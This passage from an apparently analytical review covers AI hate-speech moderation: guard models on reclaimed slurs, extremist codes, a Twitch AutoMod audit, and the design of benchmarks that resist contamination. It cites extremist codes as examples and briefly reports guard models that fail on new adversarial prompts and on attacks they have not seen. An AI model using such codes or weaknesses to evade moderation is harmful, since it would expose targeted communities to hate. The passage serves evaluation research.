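To steer the models, Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. F1 for detecting reclaimed uses rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate its policy. That is still below the 0.74 that would result from labeling every text "reclaimed", since about 59% of the texts contained reclaimed uses.

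ShieldGemma improved mostly by becoming more lenient towards the slurs, not by telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The new sentence lowered its average estimated probability that a text broke the rules by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the slur against Black people, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13.

The reasoning layer consists of the explanations some systems wrote. These mentioned features such as emoji and hashtags when models had no definitions, but repeated words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", when definitions were included. "Reclamatory" even became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of derogatory verdicts. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

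That comparison is rough, because word frequencies and F1 scores have no common scale, and some of the F1 gains were large. Only the longer prompt instructed models to assume that the writer belonged to the group, as the annotators had done, so part of the improvement may come from that shared assumption. The result still gives moderators a reason to check a model's verdicts, because a model can quote a new rule in its explanation without applying it correctly.

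### From reclaimed slurs to extremist codes

Models tend to flag slurs by default, although a slur that looks hostile may be friendly. Extremist codes pose the reverse problem, as models tend to allow a code that looks harmless but may be hostile.

A definition may help more with new codes than with reclaimed slurs. The models in the audit already had the meanings of the slurs but lacked information about the writer. With a new code, a model lacks the meaning, which a sentence can supply. Definitions and example posts helped models considerably with community slang and incel terms.

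Once the model has been given a code's meaning, however, it still has to judge each use, often from a few words, as it does with slurs. ShieldGemma's result suggests that a sentence about 88 in the policy could make the model more likely to flag any post containing the number. The triple parentheses pose both problems, because Jewish users reclaimed a code that antisemites had invented.

Chance and Chang expect definitions in prompts to fail for fast-changing language because the definitions are static. This seems too pessimistic, since a moderator can edit a prompt in minutes. The audit also tested none of the newer models designed to follow custom policies. A better test for this purpose would compare a model's verdicts on hostile and innocent posts containing the same code, before and after someone adds the code's definition to the prompt.

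### What Twitch's filter missed and blocked

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, the automated chat filter on the live-streaming platform Twitch, to measure both how much hate it missed and how much harmless speech it blocked. The researchers set AutoMod to its strictest level for discriminatory language and sent more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets to private channels that only they could see.

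AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On the two datasets of implicit hate, which uses stereotypes and insinuation, it caught only 6 to 7%. Shukla and colleagues then took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. It blocked all of them, which is strong evidence that it relied on the slurs.

To test how Twitch's AutoMod handles harmless speech, the researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow some such words when the empowering intent is clear. These sentences were chosen to be difficult, but across the four datasets, AutoMod blocked about 16% of the harmless messages.

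A stricter setting would not have fixed both problems. Language models that received Twitch's guidelines in a prompt had higher recall and F1 scores, so a written policy may work better here. The tests ran in December 2024 and January 2025, and Twitch may have changed AutoMod since.

### Who bears the cost of false alarms

False alarms particularly harm people who use coded wording to protect themselves. Some marginalised users respell words because they expect platforms to suppress their posts, and Black users have reported censoring themselves to avoid such suppression. A company that banned all wording that avoids moderation would punish users who respell words for adapting to its earlier mistakes. In tests by Chance and colleagues, Perspective gave every text containing the slur against Black people an identity-attack score of at least 0.40, even when annotators saw no hate in it.

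The damage can also affect later models. Hartmann and colleagues explain that when developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, it disproportionately removed text containing African American English and reclaimed slurs. A model trained on fewer examples of this language will probably interpret it less accurately.

The errors may fall repeatedly on the same ordinary users of a number, emoji or phrase. Someone born in 1988 who has 88 in their username could be flagged for every post. They may never have heard of the code, so they wouldn't know what to change. If the platform counts flags towards a suspension, even a small error rate per post could get some users suspended.

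### Human and community judgment

The ICCT proposes that AI screen posts first and trained moderators make these decisions, looking for five kinds of evidence: concealed meaning, links to extremist groups, distorted references to history or current events, prompts to act, and a presumed intent to cause harm. More than one moderator would review difficult cases. This is a sensible use of people, but the ICCT does not test how accurately moderators identify the five kinds of evidence.

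Some codes also take specialist knowledge to recognise. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, studied harmful algospeak in Reddit discussions about climate change. They found that general readers could recognise euphemistic labels, but only experts recognised misused scientific jargon. They recommend educating users about the labels and relying on experts for the jargon. By analogy, many people could learn to recognise a common number code, but an obscure Klan acronym may need a specialist. The analogy is loose because climate discussions differ a lot from extremist forums.

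Community members disagree about reclaimed slurs, so they don't provide a single correct answer either. A second reviewer can show that a case is doubtful without settling it. When reviewers split, leaving the post up or choosing a milder response is usually better than removing it.

The main objection to human review is scale. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. If each post took ten seconds to read, reading a day's posts would take about 1,300 people working eight-hour shifts. If a model flagged 3% of posts, roughly Gemini's rate in the random sample, about 40 people could review the flags, or 80 with two reviewers per post. Many platforms could afford that, but Gemini missed a third of the violations, so reviewers would never see those posts.

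At the highest price that Majumdar and colleagues report for Gemini, about 1.2 cents per post, checking every post on Bluesky would cost around $45,000 a day. Gemma 4, an open model, came close to Gemini's accuracy and processed about 49 posts with images a minute, so roughly 53 copies could keep up with Bluesky.

The work is also hard on reviewers, who spend hours reading hatred. Relying on members of targeted communities puts much of that burden on the people the posts attack. Chance and colleagues gave their annotators two weeks for 100 texts and encouraged breaks, conditions that a commercial moderation team is unlikely to match.

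Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning doesn't depend on who is speaking, and sending the rest to human reviewers. A platform could let a guard model handle "six gorillion" and have reviewers judge doubtful uses of 88.

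## Fixed test sets and tests that are renewed

To choose between guard models, a company needs test scores it can trust. Most published tests of hate detection are static benchmarks, which stay the same after publication. This makes it easy to compare old and new models, but the scores become more misleading as the test ages. The test lacks newer codes, its examples end up in training data, and developers tune their models to its patterns.

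### Missing codes

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a well-known static benchmark of 3,728 short English texts in 29 groups, each of which tests one ability. Eighteen groups contain hateful texts, such as threats, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them. The harmless texts are the most useful part. In December 2020, Perspective correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful texts but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It classified as harmless only 15.6% of the texts that quoted hate to condemn it.

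HateCheck contains no code coined after 2020, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it can't test language change. It would have been a weak test of extremist codes even when it was new. Its seven target groups don't include Jews, and Röttger and colleagues dropped any text unless at least four of five annotators agreed with its label, which would exclude many dog whistles.

A tester can find out whether missing codes matter by running the same models on newer, dated posts and checking whether their ranking changes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues made a similar comparison, ranking 20 models on HateCheck, three other hate-speech benchmarks and their own two tests of changing language. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The eight correlations between the benchmarks and the tests of changing language ranged from −0.31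 to 0.19, while the correlations among the four benchmarks averaged 0.36.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks are unreliable predictors over time. The margin of error for each of the eight correlations includes zero, so the results give no sign that a good benchmark score predicts good performance on changing language, but they don't show that it predicts poor performance either. One of the two tests used Reddit posts from a dataset about online attacks in Singapore, so differences in place and platform may also have lowered the correlations.

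### Examples in the training data

Once a test is public, its examples can end up in the data used to train the next model, which may then memorize the answers. Developers can check for this by searching the training data for test items, but outsiders seldom have access to that data. They have to look for signs in the model itself, for instance by measuring whether it assigns unusually high probability to the test's wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that such signals can be weak in modern models and that contamination is hardest to detect in closed ones.

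It is usually more practical to compare results on items from before and after a model's training cutoff, as Kim and colleagues did with Korean words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes an early case in which GPT-4 did far worse on the harder competition problems released after its cutoff. The same comparison would work for codes, as long as the newer ones were no harder to interpret.

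Without that condition, the result can be ambiguous. In *GuardNet* (2026), a classifier for attacks on language models had a perfect F1 of 1.0 on a test that overlapped with public data. Its F1 was zero on 200 items it had not seen, so it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorisation, but memorisation alone would seldom reduce a score to zero, and the two tests may have required the classifier to detect different things.

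### Tuning to a test's habits

Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its items. If most of the hateful items in a benchmark are blunt sentences, a model that has learned to spot blunt sentences will score well on it. A tester can detect this by having other people write new items for the same task, keeping them hidden, and comparing the model's scores on the old and new items.

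*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of 1,300 published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones placed harmful requests in a context that the model had to understand, so the gap reflects both tuning to published prompts and a real increase in difficulty. It is still a good reason to keep part of a test hidden, since the score on the published prompts did not reveal the weakness.

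The DynaHate collection, which later supplied many of the texts for the audit of reclaimed slurs, was an attempt to stop models from relying on such habits. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write texts that would fool a classifier. After each round, they trained a new classifier on the results, and the annotators then tried to fool that one. Four rounds produced 41,255 texts. The share of attempts that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last, even though the annotators had become more skilled. Implicit hostility remained difficult, with an error rate of 46.4% over the rounds that recorded it, compared with 18.2% for threats.

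Over the four rounds, accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. Vidgen and colleagues point out that their project and HateCheck were not fully independent. In the second round, they gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests similar weaknesses. They also found 21 texts that matched HateCheck items apart from capitals and punctuation. These amount to about 0.6% of HateCheck, far too few to explain a rise of 35 percentage points, so the overlap in weaknesses is the greater concern.

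The improvement did not carry over to dated posts. When Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran the classifiers from the four rounds on their Reddit posts, the first classifier had an average macro-F1 of 0.598 and the last had 0.592. DynaHate is also now a fixed dataset. The process that produced it could have continued indefinitely, but anyone who downloads the data gets the tricks that annotators thought of in 2020.

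### FBHM and the habits of meme collections

Memes provide the clearest example of models depending on patterns in a test set. *FBHM* consists of 5,000 memes that combine 25 rhetorical functions, such as sarcasm or a visual metaphor, with ten target groups. Four researchers spent about a month studying current memes, chose 500 templates and made ten versions of each, changing only the group. If a model detects the version about Muslims but misses the one about disabled people, the template can't be the reason.

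The table shows macro-F1 on Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset and on *FBHM*. The last two columns show the results when the models received some of the new memes as examples.

| Model | Facebook's memes | FBHM | FBHM, examples in the prompt | FBHM, steered with 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL, trained on Facebook's memes | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
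| Pixtral | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Two-thirds of the test memes are hateful, so labelling them by coin toss would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49. None of the models did much better than that at first. Pixtral did worse because it called nearly every meme hateful, and calling every meme hateful would score 0.40.

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a learned adjustment to its internal state at each layer. Training pushes the model to answer as it would with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, and also rewards the correct label. The best steered model, a Qwen3-VL trained on misogynistic memes, scored 0.75. Examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-VL's score by only three points, so the reward for correct labels probably accounts for most of the gain from steering. InternVL gained much less, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same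 500 memes hardly helped any model.

Training on Facebook's memes raised Qwen3-VL's score on those memes by six points but did not improve its score on *FBHM*, which is good evidence that it had learned patterns specific to Facebook's collection. The quick recovery also supports this, because 500 memes from 50 templates are too few to teach a model what hatred is, though they may be enough to teach it which of its existing abilities to use. However, the same researchers made the examples and the test memes, so the steered models may have learned patterns specific to *FBHM* instead.

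The low scores do not show that Facebook's dataset has aged. The memes in *FBHM* are newer, but they also differ in design, in the mix of groups and possibly in what counts as hateful. For example, *FBHM* includes memes about men and white people, whom Vidgen and colleagues left out of their definition of hate. A model could have failed in the same way even if both collections had appeared in the same month. To measure ageing, researchers would have to build memes with the same 25 functions from different years' material and compare the scores. *FBHM* is static and will need replacing as memes change.

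### Tests that change by date or event

Some newer benchmarks replace their questions regularly. *Position* (2026) reports that LiveBench, a general test of abilities such as mathematics and coding, replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole test changes in roughly six months. This works well against memorised answers but would suit extremist codes less well, because people still use older codes such as 88. A test that dropped 88 after six months could not show whether a model had stopped recognising it.

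*LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese-language safety benchmark. Li and colleagues collect new examples from public incidents and community feedback, have a language model write variations, and check the results by hand. They remove questions that most mainstream models reliably pass. The second version, from December 2025, ranked 57 models on 852 questions, including 207 on fairness and bias, a category that covers hateful content. The questions are secret, but developers can request detailed reports on their own models. Li and colleagues scheduled the next version for March 2026, with new sections on image generation and AI agents.

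Removing easy questions keeps the ranking informative, but it makes versions of the test hard to compare and could hide the loss of an old ability. The scores are also relative, because Li and colleagues use Elo ratings, which rise when a model beats others in paired comparisons. If every model missed the same new code, no rating would change. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the comparisons. It agreed with human annotators in 98.5% of 200 sampled comparisons, but it could not penalise a model for missing a code that DeepSeek-V3.2 also failed to recognise.

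*SafetyQuizzer* (Shi, Jing and colleagues, 2025) renews its Chinese safety questions by retrieving reports of recent events and having a language model write questions about them. This method could quickly produce a test for a code such as the fire extinguisher emoji, which came from a widely reported attack, but it would probably miss a word like "goyslop" during the years when only forum users wrote it.

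None of these benchmarks reacts to the model during the test, as a person trying to evade moderation would. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models missed an average of 38% of harmful texts in a fixed test and 80% when the test adapted to their answers, although the material was Chinese and not extremist.

### What a dated test of codes should report

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which is about testing AI agents' security skills, proposes combining a stable set of tasks with a changing one. The same approach would suit tests of extremist codes, with a stable set to check whether a model still recognises 88 and the triple parentheses, and a changing set to check how it handles recent codes.

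Each code would need a first-seen date, preferably one per platform, because a code such as the triple parentheses can reach different platforms at different times. Researchers would have to revise these dates when they found earlier uses. RepMD's quarterly test sets include dates for the memes, but a recent meme may contain a much older code.

With those dates, the test could report results by the age of the code. The figures below are invented.

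| Age of the code | Hateful uses caught | Harmless uses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2 years | 92% | 6% |
| 6 months to 2 years | 74% | 9% |
| Under 6 months | 31% | 2% |

If 80% of the hateful posts in the test used the oldest codes, 15% the middle group and 5% the newest, overall recall would be 86%, which would barely reflect the failure on new codes. The test also needs harmless uses of the same words, numbers or images, to count false alarms. The 2% false alarm rate in the last row doesn't show that the model can recognize harmless uses, because a model that has never encountered a code will allow nearly every use of it.

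New codes may also be harder to interpret than old ones, whatever the model's training data. To separate the effects of age and difficulty, testers could keep each year's codes as a set and rerun it on later models. If recall on the 2026 codes rose from 31% to 85% by 2028, the earlier models probably missed so many because the codes were new.

The number of codes limits the precision of the results. A thousand posts containing ten new codes provide little more evidence about new codes in general than ten separate trials. If a model recognised six of the ten, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points either way. The test would also leave out codes that nobody had noticed, as FETCH! does.

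Measuring response delay requires repeated testing. Every week, testers could run the current codes through a deployed system and record when it first met a threshold for each code, such as catching 80% of the hateful uses while flagging no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Their results would have to include the codes for which the system had not yet met the threshold. Suppose it met the threshold for three codes after two, three and four months, and had not met it for two others after ten. The average delay for the three successes is three months, but the median for all five codes is four, and the testers should also report that two remain uncovered.

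Testers should keep part of the test hidden, with items that match the public ones in age and type. A much lower score on the hidden part would suggest that the system had memorised the public items or been tuned to them. Sending hidden items through a company's ordinary service also gives them to the company, so testers would need either an agreement that the company won't keep the items or a fresh set for each round.

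### The cost of labels and the risk of publicity

Labelling the posts might cost less than expected. If a team adds 30 codes each quarter, with 100 posts per code, and three annotators each spend a minute on every post, the work takes 150 hours. At the £16 an hour that Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators, that would cost £2,400. Specialists at five times that rate would cost £12,000, and a large AI company could easily afford even that.

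Finding the material is harder. A month-old code may have few public uses, and a specialist has to establish what it means and which uses are harmless. Defining hatred in a form that a test can apply also takes expert time. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), an expert on hateful content spent about 15 hours assessing three structured definitions of hate-based rhetoric. Two came from AI systems and one from a published academic scheme, and the expert gave all three the lowest possible mark for clarity. One expert's marks are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI can draft a definition, though someone still has to correct it.

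Publishing a current test could teach people new codes, as could a public version of the Decoding Hate dashboard. Publishing scores for each code would also show which ones the models miss. *FBHM* describes a plan to give its memes only to vetted researchers for a similar reason. But outsiders can't check disputed labels in a secret test. If such a test treated "America First" as a hateful code, the people it affected would have no way to object. Di Bonaventura and colleagues could compare benchmarks only because they had access to the data.

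Delaying the publication of new codes would resolve much of this conflict. The testers could immediately publish overall scores for each age group of codes, share the newest codes only with safety teams and vetted researchers, and release each code with its labels once it was widely known. Publicity would help new codes most, and they would also lose the most test value if they entered training data. In the meantime, an independent panel could check the hidden labels and whether the test contained enough harmless uses of political slogans.
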